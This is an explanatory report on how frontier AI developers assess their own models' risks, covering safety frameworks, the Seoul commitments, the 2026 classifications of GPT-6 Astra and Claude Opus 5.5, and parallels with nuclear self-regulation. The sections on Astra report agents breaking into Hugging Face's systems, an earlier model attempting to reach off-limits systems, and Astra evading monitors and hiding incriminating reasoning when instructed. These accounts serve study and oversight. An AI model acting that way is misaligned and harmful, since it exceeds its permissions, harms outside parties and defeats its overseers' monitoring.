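# Industry self-assessment of frontier AI risks: how it works, where it fails and whether safety claims serve competitive advantage

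## What is industry self-assessment of frontier AI risks, and how did governments come to rely on it?

Industry self-assessment of frontier AI risks means that the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide for themselves how dangerous those systems are and what precautions to take. They assess severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping its developer's control. Governments have mostly accepted this arrangement. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written by more than 30 authors with guidance from over 100 experts, states that most efforts to manage these risks remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

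A *frontier model* is a model at or near the highest level of general capability when its developer builds it. Models lose this status as more capable ones are built. Claude 2, made by the American company Anthropic, was a frontier model in 2023 but is now far less capable than the leading models. A company that trains frontier models is called a frontier developer, or "lab".

*Self-assessment* means that a developer judges for itself how dangerous its model is and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Safeguards are measures that limit harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its users or protecting it against theft. According to an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ran its own tests in 2025 and could not rule out that a new model would help people create biological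 weapons. Each company then decided for itself to add stronger protections.

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the usual logic when he presented his company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, at a summit in November 2023 (Amodei (2023), *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). He said that if a model shows certain dangerous abilities, the company will not release it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place. The level of ability that triggers the stronger safeguards is called a *capability threshold*.

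A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise, often made to a government, that no law enforces. In July 2023, several leading AI companies promised the White House that they would put their systems through internal and external security testing before release, according to *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a note by the British law firm Slaughter and May.

A *technical standard* is a written specification of how to do or measure something, precise enough that two people who check the same object should reach the same answer. One example is the US government's biosafety levels, which set out how laboratories must handle dangerous biological materials. Anthropic modelled its framework loosely on these levels, but Anthropic (2023) acknowledged in version 1.0 of the policy that the highest biosafety levels cover specific pathogens that exist today, whereas the higher AI levels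 concern systems that nobody has yet built. A framework is also much easier to change than an established standard, because the company it governs writes it. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to 2026.

### Four questions inside one word

Arguments about self-assessment tend to confuse four questions: who writes the safety rule, who tests the model against it, who judges whether the result is acceptable, and who can punish a company that breaks the rule.

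Anthropic's first policy for assessing its own models sorted them into AI Safety Levels. A model would reach the third level, ASL-3, if access to it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with what search engines and textbooks already offer, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as a 50% success rate across a list of tasks. It wrote these definitions with advice from ARC Evals, an outside evaluation group, and committed to running the tests and developing them with specialists in biosecurity and other fields. Anthropic also judged the outcome, placing Claude 2 at ASL-2 on its own estimate that the model did not yet appear to present a significant risk of catastrophe.

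Anthropic committed itself to pause training or delay a release if its safety work fell behind its models, but no law required it to do so and no regulator was responsible for penalising a breach. Internally, the board had to approve any change to the policy, and Amodei told the summit that a compliance officer reported to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of experts with no financial stake in the company. Such checks may well influence what a company does, but they are part of its own governance, and an outsider who thinks Anthropic has misjudged a model cannot trigger them.

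Under pure self-assessment, then, the company writes the rule, runs the tests and judges the result, and nobody can punish a breach.

The questions are kept separate because the answer to one can change without changing the others. If an outside organisation tests a model before release, the company may still have written the rule and may decide what the findings mean. If a law obliges a company to follow its own framework, someone can punish a breach, but the company still writes the rule. A statement that a model has had "independent testing" therefore answers only the second of the four questions.

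### From one company's policy to a diplomatic text

METR, rather than the AI companies, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023, two months after the White House commitments. In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) noted that the precautions for its current models overlapped significantly with those commitments. The policy added a plan for later, more dangerous models, including a commitment to stop if the safeguards were not ready. It covered only catastrophes, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

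The British government was meanwhile preparing the first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies beforehand and explained in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) that this would show how they were putting their voluntary commitments into practice. The document set out nine practices for such policies, six of which the government tied to what leading companies had promised in July. The first, "responsible capability scaling", had the same core as Anthropic's policy, which was that a developer should fix risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific precautions at each, and be prepared to pause if the precautions are missing. Anthropic welcomed this and said it would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it described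 its own policy as a set of protocols that it was "unilaterally adopting". That was accurate, because the government had asked companies to publish their policies but had not claimed a power to approve them.

In his Bletchley speech, Amodei called company frameworks a "prototype" for regulation and said they were no substitute for it. He hoped governments would take the best elements of each framework and build testing and auditing regimes from them, with oversight. He argued for starting with companies because developers can predict that models will improve in general, but find it very hard to predict when a model will acquire a specific skill. Someone therefore has to test often during training, when the developer has the model.

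Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their systems before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### What companies promised at Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which turned frameworks from a habit of a few labs into an international expectation. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the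 Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. More organisations joined later. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows additions on 7 February 2025, and METR puts the eventual total at twenty.

The central promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. Eight numbered paragraphs, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, set out what the companies would do:

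- assess the risks of their models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training (paragraph I);
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how they chose them (II);
- describe the precautions that will keep risks below those thresholds (III);
- lay down what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or releasing it at all (IV);
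- keep investing in their ability to do all this, and assign people and resources to it (V and VI);
- be open with the public about how they carry out these promises, and explain how outsiders take part, if they do (VII and VIII).

The signatories also affirmed current good practices, such as testing models through internal and external red-teaming (attempts to break a model's safeguards), protecting model weights from theft, and publicly reporting what a model can and cannot do.

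Under the commitments, companies set the thresholds, with "input from trusted actors" that can include their home governments "as appropriate". Companies also do the testing, and should consider the results of outside evaluators, again as appropriate. Companies then decide whether to go ahead with a model, and may do so "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The commitments require that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they do not assign that assessment to anyone outside the company.

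None of the eight paragraphs contains a penalty. A company that changes its approach must explain the change publicly. Companies may still withhold sensitive commercial information if releasing it would do disproportionate harm. This is close to pure self-assessment, with disclosure added. Disclosure has some value because once a company has put a threshold in writing, journalists, researchers and rivals can quote it back to the company.

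Several people who welcomed the commitments in the British government's release said that more would have to follow. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said the commitments would "obviously" have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, saw them as a foundation for domestic regulation. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, said governments lacked the visibility to assess the risks of frontier models themselves.

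Ministers were vaguer about what would come next. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The government later worked on a bill that, according to press reports summarised in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, would make the companies' existing promises legally binding.

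In Seoul, governments also agreed to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe, and aimed to have proposals ready for discussion before the summit in France. Transformer's *Leaked*, a news report based on an advance copy of the Paris summit statement, found that the statement did not build on any of the commitments from earlier summits. By then, companies had at least produced documents under their own commitments. Reliance on company thresholds seems to have grown partly because governments had not set shared thresholds of their own.

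### Twelve frameworks

OpenAI adopted a framework in 2023, and Google DeepMind released its first in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* reports. Many other companies published theirs close to the Paris deadline. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, which contains a copy of METR's index, dates Meta's framework to 3 February 2025 and Microsoft's to 8 February. Google DeepMind revised its framework the same month. In a statement for the Paris summit, OpenAI said its own upcoming revision was part of keeping its Seoul commitment.

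Bengio and colleagues counted at least twelve companies with frameworks in November 2025, and found that the number had more than doubled during the year. The increase came early in the year, as the March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) already listed twelve. METR still counted twelve in December: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The deadline appears to have prompted the companies that were going to comply to do so, and the count then stopped rising.

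Eight of the twenty signatories are missing from that list. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had published nothing of the kind (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI). It has a separate category for IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as having failed to honour the commitment.

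The twelve documents also differ in substance. METR found that all of them describe precautions for releasing a model, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release and eight state conditions for halting development. Cohere's states no conditions for halting either, although the Seoul signatories had promised to halt both in the extreme case. The companies also chose which dangers to cover. Most frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research, whereas Cohere's covers risks such as malware, illegal discrimination and insecure code. These differences are large for documents that respond to the same eight paragraphs, and they arose because each company could write its own rule.

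Vague wording makes the third question even harder to answer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, concluded that the commitments are often too loose for a reader to predict what a company will decide or to determine afterwards whether it kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

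Lawmakers have begun to adopt parts of the framework model. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act has signatories define measurable tiers of risk, according to passages METR quotes.

### Two disputes

One dispute is about whether to trust a company to test its own product. The company knows the product better than anyone else does, but it loses money and time if the result is bad. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this problem when the first framework came out. He said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks* that because the company both releases models and tests them, there is "a temptation to make the tests too easy". Anthropic responded by requiring board approval for changes to the policy. Whether that is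 enough, for Anthropic or for a company with a less attentive board, depends on how the tests work, what companies have done when keeping a promise hurt their business, and whether anyone outside can check.

The other dispute is about motive. When Anthropic published its framework, it hoped other labs would adopt the same approach as a standard, so that competition would reward safety in a "race to the top". Amodei then invited governments to base regulation on such frameworks. This can be read as an attempt to raise safety standards for everyone. A more sceptical reading is that warnings about danger and calls for regulation also protect the leading developers from newer competitors, because a law on this pattern would require frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have and that Mistral or Zhipu would have to build from nothing. Both readings can be true, since a company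 can sincerely fear a risk and still benefit from the rule against it. Evidence that a rule favours the companies that asked for it would therefore not show, by itself, that their warnings were false.

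## How does a company assess the risks of its own model?

A developer that follows its own safety framework first chooses which dangers to look for, sets capability thresholds for them and tests the model. It then compares the results with the thresholds, and people at the company decide what most of the results mean. The developer adds safeguards, judges how much risk remains and decides whether to release the model. Finally, it publishes a system card, a document that reports the tests and the company's conclusions.

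OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers each of these steps and names the people responsible, so it helps show where an assessment moves from measurement to judgement.

### From a list of dangers to a release

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the AI to the harm, and the company must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which for OpenAI means that it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be new, in that nobody could have caused it with the tools of about 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met the criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research.

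The choice of areas matters because a danger not on the list cannot hold up a release under the framework. OpenAI dropped persuasion in the same revision, saying it did not meet the criteria, and now handles it through usage policies and other rules. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a secondary list of research topics, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

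OpenAI sets two thresholds for each area it tracks. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, while a Critical model might enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In AI research, a High model has the same effect, relative to 2024, as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. These definitions describe real-world effects, most of which are hard to test directly, since OpenAI cannot ask novices to build a weapon to see whether the model helps.

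OpenAI uses proxies to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities. It runs every covered model through automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have those capabilities. If the advisory group wants more evidence, it can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or expert red-teaming. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best tools available, because a real attacker might find a way around the refusals. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

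The biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how much an assessment can depend on method. One test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge and an indicative threshold of 80%, based on experts' answers. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI relied on the higher figure, which is the cautious choice. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests for the High level, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

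OpenAI introduced three new tests for the Critical level in biology and acknowledged that setting a threshold for each was difficult. It settled on provisional thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In one test, the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells using receptors from 35 mammals, and OpenAI compares the predictions with unpublished laboratory results. Astra's best measured score was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.75, which was based on expert opinion.

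The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel appointed by OpenAI's leadership. The panel does not have to follow the scores. It can decide that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. OpenAI expects it to use "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

A model that has reached High needs safeguards before release, and one that has reached Critical also needs them during development, because it could cause harm while still inside the company. Staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, which protections address each route, how well they work and how much risk is left. OpenAI considers two main routes. A malicious user might get dangerous help from the model, or the model itself might cause the harm because it is *misaligned*, meaning that it acts against what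 its developers and users intend.

The panel then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, taking into account the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI gives no number for "sufficiently". A critique from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described the suggested protections against misuse as reasonable directions but called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Two careful reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same report without breaking a rule.

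The panel only makes a recommendation. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the panel's participation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI then publishes its test results and its reasons for releasing the model, but it may shorten or redact them to protect safety or intellectual property. Astra's system card, for example, summarizes the Safeguards Report and leaves out details that could help attackers.

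### How the three companies' frameworks differ

The text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, but by August it was rewriting that document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

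Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out a broadly similar procedure. The company identifies risks, assesses them before counting any safeguards and then considers how to reduce them. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) described these as the threats that need its most rigorous governance, and said it applies some safeguards before a model reaches them. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, added another kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain areas. It also merged two risk areas, misalignment and AI that automates machine-learning research.

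Before Google DeepMind deploys a model broadly, an internal governance body must approve a *safety case*, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' policies. A safety case is a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the April revision of the framework an improvement overall, but called the new governance section thin and found that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

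Anthropic has moved away from the pattern it started, in which each capability level had its own required protections. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. An appendix now contains notes on the AI Safety Levels that organised the 2023 policy.

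The roadmap contains goals for the company's own safety work. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic reported that it had met its goal of launching a set of ambitious research projects and replaced it with more detailed goals. The company assesses the dangers in its Risk Reports, and the policy sets rules for their contents, redactions and outside review. This approach seems to rely more on a written argument about risk and less on a fixed list of precautions. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the change, the research organisation GovAI considered it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow.

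Anthropic still uses capability thresholds. The CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, CB-2 covers help with novel ones, and another threshold covers the automation of AI research.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Thresholds | High and Critical, in three areas | Include CB-1, CB-2 and automated AI research | Critical Capability Levels, plus Tracked Capability Levels in some areas |
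| Safeguards | High: before release. Critical: during development too, with a halt until OpenAI has specified the standard | Risk Reports assess the risk; a roadmap sets goals for improvement | Some apply before a model reaches a critical level; a safety case must precede broad deployment |
| Decision | Chief executive or designee; the board may reverse it | The company; its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review | An internal governance body approves the safety case |

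The companies also differ on who can bring in outside reviewers. OpenAI works with external evaluators when it decides that a release warrants it and when suitable ones are available. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report since 29 April 2026, and it also approves the reviewers the company selects. Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly, but none of these arrangements lets the Trust veto a release.

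### OpenAI classifies GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI based its statement on a few days of internal tests and on expert opinion.

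OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached the Critical level, or that it forecasts will reach it, whether or not it plans to release them. This rule clearly applied at this point. OpenAI tightened security around Astra, extended monitoring to all uses of it as an agent (where the model takes actions for itself), and paused internal work with it that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

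A stronger rule may have applied too. For each Critical threshold, OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework sets out security controls for High models only. Whether OpenAI had to stop work on Astra in August depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold, and on when the new controls amounted to a Critical standard. The framework does not specify either. On the strictest reading, all development should have stopped on 7 August until the new standard was ready. OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls.

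OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, while a significant number of tasks remained on hold. If the monitoring system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it would alert staff, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

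OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. The best-known halt of the summer therefore followed an accident rather than a test score crossing a threshold. According to OpenAI, Astra was not involved in the break-in. In response to the Astra finding, OpenAI added further restrictions, such as monitoring whenever anyone at the company ran the model with tools.

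In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework eleven days after the first warning about Astra. On 1 September, it named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026), applying the 2025 definition almost word for word. Four days earlier, it had restarted the large training run that it had held back.

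The evidence for the classification came partly from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. One of these, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warned that the model might have seen some of the flaws in training. In one case Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one from memory. OpenAI then built a set of 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on these than the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

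The expert-led tests matched the wording of the threshold more closely. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The specialists found that the browser build they had tested lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a flaw in a well-protected operating system and use it to gain higher privileges.

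Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successful attacks affected browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI included these results in the system card.

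The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI does not define "many" or say how well protected a "hardened" system must be. Its written account of the cyber tests also gives no score at which a model becomes Critical. An assessor could have cited Irregular's results to keep Astra at High or the browser to move it up to Critical. OpenAI chose the higher level and accepted delays and restrictions as a result. This is some evidence that self-assessment can produce an answer that costs the company money, although claiming to have built an exceptionally powerful model is also good publicity.

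OpenAI then assessed the safeguards. When testers used prompts designed to get round Astra's refusals on cybersecurity, the model refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the automated filters that add protection in the released product. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Four outside red-teaming organisations found no bypass severe enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. The company's own searches did find some new ones, which it tried to block.

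OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen such behaviour when it asked for it, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

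There is no formula for combining a 91.5% refusal rate with a monitor that the model can sometimes evade, so the Safety Advisory Group weighed the evidence and made a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September but at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with plans to extend them to verified defenders. This restriction follows an option in the framework called trust-based access, in which the company argues that a capability is safe enough because of who can use it.

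### Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 concluded that the model had crossed the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, and that the risk from misalignment was "low". All three conclusions involve both tests and judgement, but in different proportions.

The CB-1 finding is the closest to a measurement. A company can test a model on existing biological methods and compare its answers with those of experts, as OpenAI did with its laboratory questions. Someone must still judge whether a model with a high score would really help a person trying to make a weapon. But if the company is unsure, it can assume that the model has crossed the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards. A mistake in this direction would cause inconvenience but wouldn't reduce safety.

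The CB-2 finding is harder to support because it is a claim that the model lacks an ability. A successful test can prove that a model can do something, but a failed one may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach. Experts therefore have to infer from the tests what a capable group could do with the model.

Anthropic also reworded this threshold in version 3.3 of its policy and called the change a clarification, according to an extract from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card that ConductAtlas reproduces. Anthropic believed that the arguments for why earlier models had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one. That may be right, but the company writes the definition, revises it and judges whether its own earlier arguments still hold.

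The misalignment finding relies most on judgement. In the system card for the previous model, Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic started from its earlier assessment that another model, Claude Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk. It found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying tendencies, and that its ability to act covertly gave no reason for less confidence than before. Anthropic therefore concluded that the risk from Opus 5 was also "very low".

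Tests help with several of those steps because they can show how capable a model is and how often it misbehaves under given conditions. But the conclusion about Opus 5 also depends on the earlier judgement about Fable 5, and if that judgement was too optimistic, the error carries over. The ratings "low" and "very low" express how confident Anthropic's assessors are after considering everything they know, and no test produces them.

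The two companies' findings on AI research show the same difference in approach. OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the indicative threshold for High. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research partly because the model was "not close to substituting for" its own research scientists and engineers. OpenAI's figure is easier to compare across models, but it covers only one part of a researcher's job. Anthropic's comparison comes closer to assessing whether a model could replace a researcher, though it is much harder for an outsider to repeat.

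The Astra and Opus 5.5 cases also differ in how easily outsiders can check the findings. OpenAI reported the flaws that Astra found to the maintainers of the affected software, who can test whether the attacks work. To check a finding of "low" misalignment risk, a reviewer would have to examine the company's evidence and reasoning, including material that a public system card may leave out.

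## Why let companies assess themselves, and how has this worked in other industries?

Much of the evidence behind a safety finding exists only inside the company that built the model. This makes the finding hard to check, but it is also the main argument for self-assessment. OpenAI warned about Astra's cyber abilities almost four weeks before the model's release. A regulator that tested models only at release would have learned of these abilities in September, when OpenAI's staff had already been working with the model for weeks. Earlier testing requires access during training, which only the developer has without needing permission.

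Developers also employ many of the people who know how to run the tests. The US National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, described the same problem in other technically complex industries, where few people have the necessary expertise and governments struggle to match private salaries. The commission doubted that regulators of offshore drilling would ever know as much as the industry.

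Fixed rules may also become outdated. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford argues that a legislator writing AI rules today has to anticipate harms that researchers barely understand and rely on new safeguards. He cites the US National Environmental Policy Act as a well-meant law that went wrong, because a full review can take more than four or five years and delay clean-energy projects. A company can change its own framework much faster, whether to correct a mistake or to drop an inconvenient precaution.

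Wildeford sees voluntary commitments as a normal stage on the way to law. Early airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and these later became the basis for federal rules. A trial period lets lawmakers see which practices work before making them compulsory. California's use of the framework model in Senate Bill 53 fits this pattern.

Voluntary practices can acquire some legal force without a new law. Wildeford notes that courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. If most developers test for biological-weapons abilities before release, a developer that skips the test becomes easier to sue. But joining an industry scheme can also protect a careless company. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study of the chemical industry, King and Lenox point out that a firm can cite its membership as evidence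 that it followed accepted practice.

### What theory predicts

Scholars of regulation have long sought a middle way between detailed government rules and no rules at all. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave a role to private regulation "by associations, by firms, by peers, and by individual consciousness" (quoted in King and Lenox). Ayres and Braithwaite pictured enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion and, if the firm does not cooperate, moves up to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence. Most firms cooperate early because they know the penalties will get worse. On this theory, self-regulation works because the state could impose harsher measures, so there is little reason to expect good results where the state can only persuade.

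In 2003, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analysed a related approach, *management-based regulation*, which requires a firm to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow the plan. Food-safety rules often work this way, with each processor identifying where its own product could become contaminated. A government can instead tell a firm which equipment to install, or limit the harm and let the firm decide how to stay under the limit. Coglianese and Lazer thought management-based regulation most useful where firms differ too much for one technical rule and where the regulator cannot easily measure the outcome.

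Both descriptions suit frontier AI, because developers build their models differently and nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe directly. A safety framework also looks much like the plan a management-based regulator would require, but under the Seoul commitments no regulator requires it, inspects it or can reject it.

Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* why economists tend to expect self-regulation to fail without penalties. The worst firms have the most to gain from joining, because membership hides how bad they are (adverse selection). Firms that have joined can adopt the rules on paper and skip the expensive work (moral hazard). Firms that stay outside can still benefit from the industry's better reputation (free riding). Other scholars reply that penalties matter less than economists think, because executives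 dislike looking bad in front of their peers, adopt their industry's norms and learn useful methods from one another. Evidence from other industries can help settle who is right.

### Nuclear power: hostages of each other

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects its members' plants. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, gave the first detailed account of how it worked and judged it a surprising success. The title comes from the chief executive of Detroit Edison, who told fellow executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Another accident at any plant might have led politicians to close them all, because electricity can come from other sources.

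The oil spill commission, which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling, reported that INPO was then inspecting each of 66 sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. Each team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing and reviewing the report.

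INPO then graded the site from one (best) to five. About 40% of sites received a one, 40% to 50% a two, and 10% to 15% a three or four. A five meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a four had to explain why on the spot. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment", according to Rees's book, cited in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012).

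Plant owners also pay less for insurance when INPO rates their sites well. They insure through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry owns and which may look at INPO's ratings. The insurer requires owners to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight, and the oil spill commission expected the insurer's board to quickly discuss withdrawing cover from any utility that left INPO.

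INPO has no legal power to close a plant, so its authority in the hardest cases depends on the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and its president met executives of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, but later inspections still found problems. INPO's concerns prompted the regulator to order a shutdown. When the company submitted a plan to restart the plant, a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned the plan and the company's management. Several top managers lost their jobs in 1988.

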